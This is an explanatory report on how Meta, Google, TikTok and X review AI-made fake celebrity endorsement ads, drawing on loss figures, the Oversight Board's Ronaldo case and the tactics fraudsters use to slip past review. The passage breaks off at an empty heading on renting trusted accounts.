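# Ad platform review of AI-made celebrity endorsements: how it works, where it fails, and who could be made responsible

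## What a fake celebrity endorsement is and how it reaches a viewer

A fake celebrity endorsement is an advertisement that uses an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or voice of a well-known person to make them appear to recommend something without their permission. Typical examples promote investments, medicines or cosmetics and run as paid ads on Facebook, Instagram, Google and other large platforms. The people behind them want the viewer's money or card details, and the product often does not exist.

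Swindlers used famous faces long before software could generate them, but convincing fakes have since become much easier to make. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining deepfake*, a guide for the advertising trade, says that a widely shared fake video of Barack Obama took about 56 hours of processing in 2018, and that an ordinary graphics card can now produce a comparable one in minutes. Voice-cloning software can sometimes work from a few seconds of recorded speech. Rijo says this kind of advertising fraud became a recognised problem for the platforms in 2023, when reporters tracked scam videos in which fake versions of Elon Musk and others promoted investment platforms that did not exist.

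### Hard cases

The definition sounds simple, but several kinds of ad sit close to its edge.

Suppose a footballer signs a contract that lets a bank generate a video of her praising its savings account. The video may be made with the same software as a fraudulent one and look just like it. It falls outside the definition because she agreed to it, but nothing in the file shows her consent, so even an accurate detector of AI-made video could not establish it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* that fraudulent celebrity ads are hard to pick out because legitimate ads with famous people are common. According to Rijo, Google requires documented permission before an advertiser uses a public figure's name, image or voice to suggest an endorsement.

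Genuine footage with a false caption is not a synthetic endorsement, because it involves no AI. A fraudster takes an old interview, changes nothing in it, and writes underneath that the speaker is explaining how she got rich. Meta would still call this "celeb-bait", its name for scam content that uses a public figure's image to draw people in, whether or not AI made it. A count of celeb-bait therefore overstates the number of synthetic endorsements by an unknown amount. The victim loses the same money either way, but duties placed on AI companies would not cover this ad. If the fraudster keeps the pictures and replaces the voice with a cloned one, the ad becomes a synthetic endorsement.

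Lookalikes are harder to classify. A filmed human double also falls outside the definition, because no AI is involved. A generated face that resembles a star without copying her falls inside it if ordinary viewers take the face for hers, and a caption with her nickname or a shirt with her number may be enough to convince them. The test depends on viewers, and a software company has none to consult when a customer asks for "a dark-haired footballer in a red shirt".

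The same footage can be parody in one setting and a synthetic endorsement in another, depending on whether the person in it "appears to recommend" the product. When a comedian generates a video of a prime minister praising toilet cleaner, viewers who get the joke do not think the prime minister uses it. If someone cuts the clip to eight seconds, removes the comedian's name and puts it in a feed next to holiday photographs, some viewers will think the prime minister does.

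A doctor who appears on local television may be known to everybody in one region and nobody elsewhere. Advertisers choose their audience, so a fraudster can show her only to the people who trust her, and to them she is as persuasive as a film star. It therefore makes sense to read "well-known" as "well known to the people the ad is aimed at". The platforms' protections don't follow that reading closely. Meta compares faces in suspicious ads with a list of public figures, which had nearly 500,000 people on it by September 2025. A list that long has room for some regional figures, but Meta has to notice the doctor first, and when it brought the scheme to the EU and the UK, it asked public figures there to opt in.

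### The path of one ad

Suppose a fraudster wants a video of Ana Duarte, a fictional footballer whom fans in Europe and the United States would recognise at once, recommending a trading app. He gives a general-purpose video generator a few press photographs of her and asks for a woman in a training jacket, sitting in a kitchen and talking to the camera. He gives a voice-cloning service a minute of a post-match interview and a script in which she says the app doubled her savings in a month. He then combines the video and audio on his own computer and adds the app's logo.

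The two generative AI providers, the companies that supply such tools, each have part of the evidence. The video company has the photographs, the prompt, the clip and whatever details the customer gave when he signed up. The clip shows a woman talking in a kitchen, which is not suspicious in itself. The voice company has the words of the endorsement, which are a better clue, but it has no images of her face. Neither company has the finished ad or learns where it will run. A production house working for a sponsor that had a genuine contract with Duarte might upload much the same material.

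To place the video, the fraudster needs an ad account, which advertisers use to build and pay for campaigns and which keeps a history of their activity. He rents one from an advertising agency, because an account with years of ordinary spending attracts less suspicion than a new one. The agency knows at least the name and payment method he uses, but it may never look at the video. Because the account belongs to the agency, the platform may not know that the fraudster exists.

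He uses the account to upload the creative, the trade's word for an ad's text, image, video or sound. He picks an audience (say, men over fifty who follow football), sets a budget and enters the address of the landing page, the web page that opens when someone clicks. The platform now has more information about the ad than anyone else in the chain. For ads on political and social issues, Meta's review software processes images, video, text, targeting and landing pages, according to *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of climate advertising. In Duarte's case, the platform's review misses two things. The landing page is a harmless football news site when the review system loads it and a trading app when a user does, a trick called cloaking. The ad also doesn't show whether Duarte agreed to it, and nobody has asked her or her agent.

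Once the ad passes review it enters the auction. Each time a user's feed has a space for an ad, the platform holds an automatic contest among the ads aimed at people like that user. In simplified form, an ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the platform's estimate of the chance that this user will respond:

score = bid × estimated chance of a response

If the fraudster bids €5 for a click and the platform expects 4 in 100 such users to click, his ad scores 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. If an honest broker bids €8 but only 1 in 100 users is expected to click, its ad scores 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 and loses the space. A trusted face makes an ad cheaper to distribute, which is also why real sponsors pay for one. The score does not account for whether the celebrity gave permission. Rijo notes that no major ad-buying platform blocks deepfakes during bidding, so stopping them depends on ad review and action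 against accounts.

Each time the ad appears on a screen, the platform records an impression. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026), a study that draws on Meta's public archive of political ads, separates impressions from unique views, the number of users who saw an ad at least once. A man who scrolls past the Duarte ad six times adds six impressions but only one unique view. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) attributes billions of impressions in the EU to millions of scam ads of all kinds, a figure that counts displays rather than people. Taken at face value, these round numbers imply something like a few hundred to a few thousand displays per ad, which would mean that removing any single ad achieves little.

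The viewer sees an ad in which Duarte, a footballer he likes, appears to be in her own kitchen. He can report the ad if he doubts it. Duarte will probably not see it, because it is targeted at men over fifty, and she may first hear of it from an angry supporter.

When he clicks, the trading app opens. The scam then resembles the pattern in *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), which the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), based on complaints it received. The victim opens an account on a realistic but fake investment platform and watches invented profits grow. He may withdraw a small sum, which persuades him to put in a larger one. Some victims then lose more to people who offer to recover the money for a fee.

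The viewer's bank is the last to be involved. It sees a customer who logged in correctly and confirmed a transfer to someone else's account, but it doesn't see the video. The platform has the video and the click but may not have a record of the transfer. One remedy the Commission proposes to Meta is to share signals about suspicious content with banks before the money moves.

### Three real cases

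The Duarte story closely matches what investigators have found. According to Rijo's summary, Brazil's data protection authority described the dominant form of deepfake advertising fraud as fabrication, paid promotion and redirection to a cloned page. The authority documented one operation that used fake videos of the model Gisele Bündchen to sell an anti-wrinkle kit that did not exist. More than R$20 million passed through the operation before police made arrests.

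In 2026 the American investor Mark Cuban accused Facebook of running fake ads in which he recommends a diabetes cure. Older people paid $294 for it, according to da Costa's *Mark Cuban Accuses Facebook of Running AI Deepfake Scams*. Cuban co-founded a real online pharmacy, so a reviewer could not reject the ad just because a medical recommendation from him seemed implausible. The likeness of the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has also appeared in scam ads, according to Investigate Europe's *Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law*. Those ads should be easier to reject, because serving defence ministers do not sell investments.

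### How much money is involved

No official body appears to publish a total for losses to synthetic celebrity endorsements. The nearest figures come from payment authorities and American agencies. Payment authorities count fraudulent transactions, regardless of what lured the payer. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports these jointly with the European Central Bank for the European Economic Area (the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Belgium's national bank has released its first such figures, reported in The Brussels Times' *Fraudulent bank transactions cost Belgians €369 million in 2025* (2026), and Austria's central bank (OeNB, 2026) has data into this year. American agencies, including the FTC and the FBI, count what victims report to them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

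| Source | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBA | €4.2 billion | 2024 | All payment fraud in the EEA: transfers, cards, direct debits, cash withdrawals, e-money |
| The Brussels Times | €369 million | 2025 | Fraudulent transactions that Belgian banks reported |
| OeNB | €50.8 million | First half of 2026 | Fraud in cashless payments in Austria (preliminary) |
| FTC | $2.1 billion | 2025 | Reported losses to scams that began on social media, through ads, posts or messages |
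| FBI | $893 million | 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
| FBI | $8.6 billion | 2025 | Investment fraud by any method |

The €4.2 billion figure is the one most likely to mislead. It was published in December 2025 but covers 2024, and there seems to be no 2025 total for the whole area yet. It includes stolen cards and much else unrelated to advertising. BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), a complaint by European consumer organisations about scam ads, describes the sum as consumers' losses. Engadget quoted the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as putting losses from "online fraud" above €4 billion a year, a looser label for a similar amount.

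For someone like Duarte's victim, a better starting point is the €2.2 billion lost through credit transfers. Users bore about 85% of that, roughly €1.9 billion, mainly because they had been tricked into sending the money. This figure still includes scams in which criminals pose as banks or companies rather than celebrities, and it leaves out victims who paid by card. Newer national figures don't show a clear trend either. Belgian losses rose 35% in 2025, while Austrian losses in the first half of 2026 were higher than in the first half of 2025 (€45.2 million) but well below those in the second half of 2025 (€70 million).

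The FTC's figure is closer to the subject because the agency records where each scam began. Investment scams made up $1.1 billion of the $2.1 billion, and the agency reports that they often started with an ad or a post. The total also includes romance scams, undelivered shopping orders and scams that began on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) lists losses of $794 million for Facebook, $425 million for WhatsApp and $234 million for Instagram. AI cannot explain the whole rise, because reported losses tripled from $261 million in 2020 to $789 million in 2021, two years before fabricated celebrities became a recognised advertising problem. True losses are probably far higher than reported ones, since the FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better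 Business Bureau. Multiplying reported losses by twenty could overstate them, though, because people who lose their savings may well complain more often than people who lose small sums.

Only the FBI's figures cover AI specifically. Of the $893 million, $632 million went to investment scams, and the bureau describes AI-generated videos and voices of "celebrities, CEOs, or trusted figures" among the methods. It also describes chatbots that keep thousands of conversations going at once, and it does not break down the losses by method. Because the AI label depends on what a complaint mentions, the figure leaves out victims who never realised that the face was fake. The FBI infers that there are many of them because investment losses overall were so much larger than those linked to AI, but the gap could also exist because most investment fraudsters did not use AI. The 4,356 AI-related investment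 complaints average about $145,000 each. A few very large losses may inflate that mean, but it is still far more than most people would hand over because of one video, so in many of these cases an ad can have been at most the first step.

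## How ad review decides whether an endorsement is genuine

The platform has to approve the Duarte video before it reaches anyone's feed, and software usually makes that decision alone. Ad review is the set of automated and human checks that a platform makes on an ad, its advertiser and the page it links to, before and after the ad runs. These checks find many signs of fraud, but they rarely establish whether Duarte agreed to the endorsement, which would settle whether it is genuine.

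### From upload to appeal

Review starts automatically when the fraudster submits his ad. On Facebook and Instagram it typically finishes within 24 hours, according to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. Google's *About the ad review process* describes a similar review, which covers the ad, its search keywords and its landing page, and takes no more than one business day for most ads. Google marks an ad that passes "Eligible" and starts to run it, while an ad that fails is marked "Disapproved" and cannot run.

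Software does most of this work. Meta runs every ad through machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from past examples to estimate whether a new ad breaks a rule. If a classifier was trained on thousands of scams in which a famous face appeared beside a promise of quick profits, it will rate the Duarte ad as more suspicious when she claims that her savings doubled than when she merely says she likes the app. In *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026), Meta announced newer systems that analyse text, images and surrounding context together to spot impersonation. Such systems could help with an ad whose parts look harmless separately but may be suspicious together, such as a footballer, a kitchen and a finance logo.

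Human reviewers get involved later, and for a minority of ads. Around 2021, Social Media Today quoted Facebook as saying it relied more on human reviewers when advertisers contested a decision than in the first review. If that is still true, human reviewers mainly see ads whose advertisers complain. A fraudster whose ad passes has no reason to complain, so a person will look at it only if a user reports it or a later check flags it.

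If Meta rejects an ad, the advertiser can edit it and submit it for review as a new ad, or ask for another review of the original. Meta can also re-check an approved ad while it is running and reject it at any time, and it warns that review may not detect every violation. On Google, changing an ad restarts the review.

Once an ad is live, users can report it, but the platform may ignore the report. According to a 2023 internal Meta document reviewed by Reuters, Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Staff aimed to reduce that to 75%. The rate for ads may differ, but the European Commission concluded in its preliminary findings of December 2026 that Meta had not given users adequate tools for reporting scam ads.

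Platforms can also act against the account behind an ad. Meta can restrict an ad account, a Page, a user or a whole business account. If it restricts only one user, that person's colleagues may still be able to advertise. According to the Reuters documents, Meta bans an advertiser for fraud only when its systems estimate the probability of fraud to be at least 95%. Google treats impersonation of a public figure as an "egregious" violation, so it suspends the account on detection, without warning, and lets the advertiser return only if an appeal succeeds.

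When suspended advertisers appeal, Google's *Unacceptable business practices* invites them to explain their relationship with the public figure and send proof, such as a contract, a credible news article or a public statement by that person. Google's published steps don't require this proof before an ad runs. A sponsor with a real contract can therefore lose its account and regain it by showing the contract, while a fraudster whose ad passes review never has to show proof.

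### What the platforms forbid

Reviewers and classifiers enforce written rules, and those rules differ in how they treat permission. Google's rule dates from March 2024 (April in France), according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads To Prohibit Using Famous People Or Brands*. Meta has two relevant rules. Its *Unacceptable Business Practices* covers advertising, and its *Fraud, Scams, and Deceptive Practices* covers all content, including ads. TikTok's rule is *Misleading and false content*, last updated in September 2025, and X's is *Deceptive and Fraudulent Content*.

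| Rule | What it forbids | Where permission comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Scamming people by posing as a public figure or faking a connection to one | "Best practices" advise advertisers to hold documented consent |
| Meta, advertising rule | Using a famous person's image together with misleading tactics as bait | Not mentioned |
| Meta, general standard | Posing as a famous person, or using their image without authorisation, in an attempt to defraud | Part of the ban |
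| TikTok | Misusing a public figure's face or voice without permission, particularly in misleading contexts | Part of the ban |
| X | Deceptive marketing and fraudulent schemes in general | Not mentioned |

Google's policy mentions consent in its best practices and examples, but the ban itself is on scamming people, so Google's position is slightly softer than the requirement Rijo describes. The difference matters little to a suspended advertiser, who will need the documents anyway.

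The wording of a platform's rule matters more when the product is real. Suppose a properly licensed broker generates a video of Duarte praising its service without asking her. TikTok's rule plainly covers this, because it lists false endorsement as an example. Google's probably does too, since one of its examples is an advertiser who uses a singer's image without permission to present the singer as a happy client of an investment service. Meta's advertising rule covers the ad only if a false endorsement is itself a "misleading tactic", and a reviewer who thinks the tactic must concern the product could let the ad through. X's advertising rule has no clause on public figures, so it would cover the ad only as a misleading claim in general, although X also has a separate ban on impersonation.

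The platforms' rules also differ on voice. Google mentions voice in its advice on consent, and TikTok's ban covers "audio or visual" likeness, while both of Meta's rules refer to the image of a famous person. An ad that played Duarte's cloned voice over film of a football stadium would still break Meta's ban on deceptive practices, and arguably its ban on pretending to be a famous person, but it would not clearly fall under the clause on famous people's images. TikTok also promises to remove the likeness of private individuals when it learns that an advertiser has used it without permission. That would help the regional doctor, whom a reviewer elsewhere might not recognise as a public figure.

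X's rule is weaker on faces but explicitly bans other parts of the Duarte scheme, cloaking and "get rich quick" promotions. Either would be enough to reject the ad without considering Duarte. A platform could therefore stop many fake endorsements without a likeness rule if it detected the fraud, but it will miss them even with a strict rule if it doesn't.

### Why review has to infer the lack of permission

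The difficulty does not come from careless drafting. It follows from a short argument:

1. An endorsement is genuine only if the person depicted agreed to it.
2. That agreement lies in a contract, an email or a conversation, and it leaves no reliable trace in the ad, the advertiser's account or the landing page.
3. Routine review examines little beyond the ad, the account and the page.
4. Routine review therefore cannot establish whether the person agreed, and has to infer a lack of permission from signs of fraud.

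Agreement sometimes leaves a trace. If Duarte posts the video on her own account, that is good evidence of her consent, but it isn't conclusive, because fraudsters take over accounts. Reuters described a Canadian air force recruiter whose Facebook profile was hacked and used to announce that she had become "crypto currency certified". A former army officer who knew her lost C$40,000, partly because he thought he was dealing with a trusted friend. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down.

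The claim about routine review is easier to dispute, because platforms can look further when they want to. Google reserves the right to consult third-party sources, and Meta has specialist teams that check whether a famous person really endorsed a product. Cost keeps such checks out of routine review. Meta reviews millions of ads a day. Suppose it reviews five million, and one in a thousand shows a public figure. If a person spent ten minutes on each of those 5,000 ads, searching for a press release or writing to an agent, the work would take about 830 hours a day, or roughly 100 full-time staff. If one ad in a hundred showed a public figure, it would take about 1,000 staff. Meta has more than 15,000 reviewers for all its content. The ad volume, the share showing public figures and the time per ad are assumptions, and ten minutes is optimistic for a contract in an unfamiliar language, but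 the estimates suggest that checking permission is possible, though expensive. Finding the 5,000 ads may be harder, since that would mean running face recognition on every ad.

Reviewers can catch many fake endorsements from signs of fraud, without knowing whether the celebrity gave permission. If the landing page is a fake trading platform, the ad should go whether or not Duarte signed something. But this approach fails for the ads that matter most here, where the fraudster rents an established account, writes a modest script and shows the review system a football news site instead of the trading platform. These steps remove most of the signs that review depends on. The missing permission is then almost the only thing wrong with the ad, and reviewers have no way to see it.

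### Would a register of consents supply the missing fact?

Suppose Duarte's agent kept a list of the companies allowed to use her likeness, and platforms checked it. If an ad showed her face and the advertiser was not on the list, the platform would hold the ad and ask whether she had approved it. Platforms could then look up permission as part of review. This would undermine the claim that review can examine only the ad, the account and the page, and the rest of the argument depends on that claim.

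Parts of such a system already exist. Google accepts contracts and public statements as proof, but only after a suspension. Meta has a list of enrolled public figures, pictures of their faces and a way to notify them, so it could ask each of them which advertisers they work with.

The defence minister Boris Pistorius presumably endorses no investments, so one standing instruction to block every ad that shows him endorsing one would cover him for years. A register of such refusals would be much easier to maintain than a register of contracts, and it would suit politicians, judges, newsreaders and anyone else whose job rules out endorsements. Mark Cuban is a harder case because he might want ads for his own pharmacy to run.

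Even with the register, the name on the ad account may not match the name on Duarte's list, because real sponsors often advertise through agencies. If a listed agency lent its account to a fraudster, the match could make his ad look safe. A list of companies also wouldn't show the limits of Duarte's consent. She may have approved one script, while the sponsor generates another in which she praises a loan. And many ads may legitimately show famous people without their consent, such as ads for a newspaper, a biography or a campaign against a politician. The platform would have to tell those apart from endorsements before it consulted the register.

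The largest obstacle is coverage, because a register would work only if the platform recognised Duarte, and only for people who had joined. Fraudsters would have a reason to switch to famous people who had not joined, and review would still have to infer from signs of fraud whether those people's endorsements were genuine. A register would therefore narrow the problem considerably without removing it.

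### Matching faces

Since 2024 Meta has used facial recognition against celeb-bait. According to Meta's *Testing new ways to combat scams*, it uses the software only when it suspects that an ad is a scam and may contain a public figure's face. The software compares that face with the public figure's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. If they match, Meta checks whether the ad is a scam and takes it down if so.

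The comparison uses an embedding, a numerical representation of a face's visual characteristics. Two photographs of one person should produce similar numbers. According to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams*, the company builds embeddings from a person's profile photos and other photos they have uploaded, and regenerates them every 12 months. Meta advises public figures to have at least one picture of themselves alone. In some cases a human makes the comparison instead. Meta immediately deletes the facial data it takes from the ad, whether or not the faces match.

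RNZ (2024) reported that the scheme began in October 2024 as a trial with about 50,000 public figures, whom Meta enrolled automatically and let opt out. Meta planned to expand it worldwide from December, except in Britain, the EU, South Korea, Texas and Illinois, where it lacked regulatory clearance. The opt-in version for Britain and the EU followed in March 2025, and in September Meta announced the same protection for South Korea. When Meta later announced lawsuits against advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam, it put the total at more than 500,000 people.

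That tenfold growth measures enrolment, and there is less evidence on results. Meta reported that expanding face matching more than doubled the volume of celeb-bait ads it detected and removed in testing. Without the number of ads missed, there is no way to tell whether detection rose from, say, 5 in every 100 celeb-bait ads to 10, or from 45 to 90.

By design, Meta does not actively match the faces of people who have not enrolled, and it deletes the embeddings of anyone who withdraws. Where people have to opt in, a celebrity who ignores the notification is not covered. The method also compares only faces, so it cannot catch an ad that uses only a cloned voice. Scam ads do use altered voices, and one of the Brazilian lawsuits concerns ads for fraudulent healthcare products that used altered images and voices of celebrities.

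Even accurate face matching can't separate real endorsements from fake ones, because both show the same face. Suppose advertisers submit 10,000 ads showing enrolled public figures, of which 9,000 are licensed and 1,000 are fraudulent. If the software recognises the face in 95% of both groups, it matches 8,550 licensed ads and 950 fraudulent ones. Fraudulent ads make up 10% of the matches, the same share as among all the submitted ads. Blocking every match would stop nine licensed ads for every fraudulent one.

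In a hypothetical case that follows Meta's order, the first step flags 60% of the fraudulent ads and 2% of the licensed ones as suspicious. The final check then correctly identifies 90% of the fraudulent ads that reach it and wrongly judges 10% of the licensed ones to be fraudulent.

| Stage | Fraudulent ads remaining | Licensed ads remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Suspected | 600 | 180 |
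| Face matched | 570 | 171 |
| Confirmed as a scam and removed | 513 | 17 |

Selecting only the ads that look suspicious raises the fraudulent share from 10% to 77%. The face match leaves it at 77%, and the final check raises it to 97%. A perfect face matcher would remove 540 scams instead of 513, while raising the share of scams that attract suspicion from 60% to 80% would remove 684. In this example, the largest group of missed scams is the 400 that never looked suspicious. Face matching cannot catch these because it never examines them.

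Matching is still useful because it separates the suspicious ads that show a famous person from the many that don't. An investment pitch from an unknown man in a suit may be honest, but if the software matches his face to a serving defence minister's, a reviewer has much stronger grounds to reject the ad.

### The Ronaldo Nazário case

The best-documented example of this process failing comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. In September 2024 a Facebook user posted a video in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário appeared to recommend an app for Plinko, a gambling game in which a ball drops through pegs. The video claimed that average players earned more than a teacher or a bus driver, and showed AI-generated pictures of both. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, the voice was out of sync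 with his lips, and the download link led to a different game called Bubble Shooter.

The post collected more than 600,000 views and more than 50 user reports. One user reported it as a scam and later appealed, but Meta did not prioritise the report or the appeal for human review. Someone had also paid to boost the post, which creates an ad from it. Meta disabled the ad for breaking its advertising rules but left the original post up, because disabling an ad did not trigger a review of the post behind it. Meta removed the post only after the Board took up the case. The Board overturned Meta's original decision in May 2025.

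The Board concluded that reviewers could have recognised this fake without specialist help. However, Meta did not allow its ordinary reviewers, who handle the great majority of reports, to enforce the ban on impersonating famous people to defraud others. Only specialist teams could enforce it, after someone had escalated the case to them. Meta told the Board that this was necessary to make sure the person depicted had not endorsed the product, and that ordinary reviewers in different regions might interpret "fake persona" inconsistently.

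Meta explained that the video did not show whether Ronaldo had agreed to the endorsement. It left that question to people who could find out, but most cases never reached them. The Board thought that Meta was probably allowing significant amounts of scam content to avoid blocking a small number of genuine endorsements. It inferred this from public reporting because it had no count of the scams that Meta let through. The Board found the trade-off especially hard to justify because real celebrities and their sponsors usually have contacts at Meta or other safeguards against wrongful removal. Meta disputed the criticism and called many of the Board's claims inaccurate, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough*.

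The case is weaker evidence about face matching, because the post dates from September 2024, a month before Meta announced its trial of the technology. The Board noted that Meta says it uses face matching to screen ads for celebrity deepfakes, yet apparently accepted this ad.

The Board recommended that Meta give ordinary reviewers a list of indicators, such as a mismatch between voice and lips, and let them act on it. Meta replied in *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025) that it was "assessing the feasibility" of changes and working on tools to help human reviewers match faces. Those tools would help reviewers identify Ronaldo faster, but they would still need a way to learn whether he had agreed to the endorsement.

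### Why "made by AI" does not mean "unauthorised"

The Board's indicators can show that a video is fake, but they don't establish that the celebrity never gave permission. In the Ronaldo case it was reasonable to infer that he hadn't, because the video was crude, the link was deceptive and the Board found no public reports of a real endorsement. These facts supported one another. Visual flaws alone would be much less reliable evidence. The Board's experts also mentioned unnatural facial movements and inconsistent lighting and shadows, but a careful fraudster can regenerate the clip until most of these are gone.

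Automated labelling did not help either. Meta told the Board that it labels misleading AI content by relying on metadata and watermarks, which a generator or editing program may leave in a file. The Ronaldo video had neither, and the user who posted it had not disclosed that AI was involved, so Meta applied no label. Meta said it had labelled a large volume of content this way, but the Board noted that Meta publishes no statistics on how well the method works.

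Even a perfect detector of AI-made video would flag the bank's licensed video along with the Duarte one. Platforms now treat AI-made advertising as an ordinary product. TikTok allows ads in which software makes a person say something they never said, if the advertiser labels them and has any permission needed. On 13 July 2026, Google began offering advertisers tools to identify and label AI-made ads (*AI labeling regulations*, 2026). As more honest advertisers use these tools, AI use in an ad becomes weaker evidence of fraud.

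Detection is more useful for enforcing a labelling rule. TikTok rejects or restricts an ad if it finds AI-made content that the advertiser has not disclosed. A reviewer who applies this rule to the Duarte video needs to know only whether AI made it and whether it carries a label, and both questions concern the ad itself. But a fraudster can add the label. The video would then satisfy the rule, and TikTok would still have to determine whether Duarte had agreed.

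### When an obvious scam breaks no rule

Platforms write many of their rules as lists of specific features, which different reviewers can apply consistently. Meta's fraud standard, for example, covers investment offers with guaranteed returns, claims that a small sum can grow into a large one, and suspicious insurance offers priced at least 30% below conventional insurers. The Duarte ad would probably break the investment rule, because she says that the app doubled her savings in a month. If the fraudster changed the line to "I only wish I had started sooner", the scam would be the same but that rule would no longer apply.

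In late 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta found that only 23% of them broke its policies, according to an internal presentation that Reuters reviewed. The presentation described the other 77% as violating "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The examples that Reuters listed were 80% discounts on a designer brand, fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as large technology companies. Reviewers could therefore apply Meta's policies correctly and still leave most of the scams on the police list online. The 23% figure can't be used to estimate what share of fake celebrity endorsements breaks the rules, because none of the listed examples involves a celebrity and the police did not choose the 146 cases at random.

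According to a second document, in April 2025 Meta staff found $250,000 worth of scam crypto ads from an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister. One employee wrote, "Current policies would not flag this account!" Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the company had removed the ads for other reasons.

The remark is puzzling, because Meta already banned pretending to be a famous person to defraud people, and the Oversight Board quoted that ban in its decision a month later. One plausible explanation is that the ban applied only to cases escalated to specialists, so it had almost no effect on decisions by automated systems and ordinary reviewers. The documents Reuters described do not show whether this is correct.

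The wording that the Board quoted covered fake personas and people pretending to be famous. Meta has since added anyone who "makes unauthorized use of an image of a famous person", which fits a synthetic endorsement better, since the fraudster behind the Duarte video never claims to be Duarte. But Meta still says it needs additional information or context to enforce this ban.

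## How advertisers hide fraudulent ads from review

Many fraudulent ads would fail review if the platform saw what users see or knew who was really paying, so advertisers hide one or the other. They show the review system a different landing page, change the ad after approval, open a new account after a ban, or rent an account that the platform treats leniently.

### Cloaking

Ad review relies on the review software being sent the same page as users. But a web server can send different pages to different visitors, and honest sites often do, for example to show prices in the local currency. The fraudster behind the Duarte ad uses this ability to send the football news to visitors that look like a platform's review software.

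Cloaking is not new. Facebook's *Taking Action Against Ad Fraud* (2019) describes a lawsuit against the company ILikeAd and two people, who allegedly tricked users into installing malware, took over their Facebook accounts and used the accounts to run ads for diet pills and counterfeit goods. Some of the ads used pictures of celebrities as bait, and some were cloaked.

Fraudsters can buy tools to do this, so they don't need technical skill. Facebook also sued Basant Gajjar, who sold cloaking software called LeadCloak, according to PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade news site. In 2024, Meta hired Propellerfish, a London consultancy, to study its Chinese advertising business. Propellerfish found Chinese firms selling tools that make fraudulent ads look innocuous, according to the Reuters articles reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

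Platforms can check for cloaking, in which an advertiser shows reviewers a different page from the one users see, by loading the page as an ordinary user would and comparing the two versions. Meta says its newer AI tools analyse cloaking, reject such ads faster and speed up its response to user reports, but it gave no detection rate when it announced them. Cloaking is strong evidence of fraud, because an advertiser with a real endorsement contract has little reason to show reviewers a false page. However, pages that differ between visitors for innocent reasons can be mistaken for cloaking, and PPC Land expects that some legitimate advertisers could face extra scrutiny as a result.

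### Changing the ad after approval

Advertisers can also change an ad after it has been approved. In the weeks before Canada's federal election of April 2025, the Social Media Lab, a Canadian research group, looked at scam ads that used the faces of Mark Carney, Pierre Poilievre and other politicians. Its paper *The Hidden Game* describes "chameleon ads", in which an advertiser gets a harmless ad approved and then replaces its pictures, text or links. The advertiser may later pause the campaign and restore the harmless version, so a reviewer responding to a victim's report may see only that version.

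One ad in Meta's public ad library had six versions, four showing running shoes and two showing well-known politicians. The library listed the ad as active from 14 March 2025, but in the roughly six weeks before the group published its findings, it ran in short bursts for a total of only 22 hours, about 2% of the time.

The pattern fits a swap but does not prove one. Meta lets advertisers run several versions of an ad at once to see which does best, so this advertiser could have submitted all six together, and review could have missed the politicians. The intermittent schedule makes a swap more likely, but the remedy depends on which explanation is right. Reviewing every edit, as Google does, would stop a swap but would not help if the classifier approves ads that show politicians promoting cryptocurrency.

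For user reports, the remedy is to show the reviewer the version of the ad that the user saw. Social Media Lab also wants Meta to archive all ads. Meta archives political and issue ads, but when it removes a scam, it often deletes the whole Facebook page, including the page's ordinary marketing ads. The researchers had to rely on their own screenshots.

### Coming back after a ban

Banning an account stops a fraudster only if they can't easily open another. On Meta's platforms, an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate are usually enough to open a user account and buy most kinds of ad. Reuters reported that nothing prevents a banned advertiser from signing up again.

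Others sell accounts in bulk. *Facebook Sues Chinese Companies Over Trademark Infringement And Cybersquatting* (Corbett, 2019) reported that Facebook had sued four companies and three people for allegedly selling fake Facebook and Instagram accounts since 2017. Similar accounts still appear in large numbers. This year, a page named Lynda Jefferson, which had no followers, advertised a face-swapping app. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found hundreds of other pages with that name that used the same profile picture or listed the same fictitious town in New Hampshire.

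Countermeasures include identity checks and blocking things that a fraudster reuses across accounts, such as a website or payment card. Meta says it blocks the websites and payment cards of advertisers it sues, and shares the blocked domains with other companies.

Meta bans ads for nudifiers, which are apps that use AI to undress people in photographs. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, counted 11,336 such ads since February 2026. At least 5,909 of them, or 52%, promoted websites or publishers that his publication, Indicator, had already reported to Meta. The true share could be lower, because an audit that starts from known names will find a lot of them. Even so, a list of reported domains should have caught thousands of these ads without any judgement about their content. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the ads in the sample. It told Indicator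 that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around moderation, which doesn't explain why known domains got through.

Some advertisers can keep running ads after a removal without opening a new account. One page ran another 340 ads after Meta removed one under its policy on child sexual exploitation.

### Renting a trusted account

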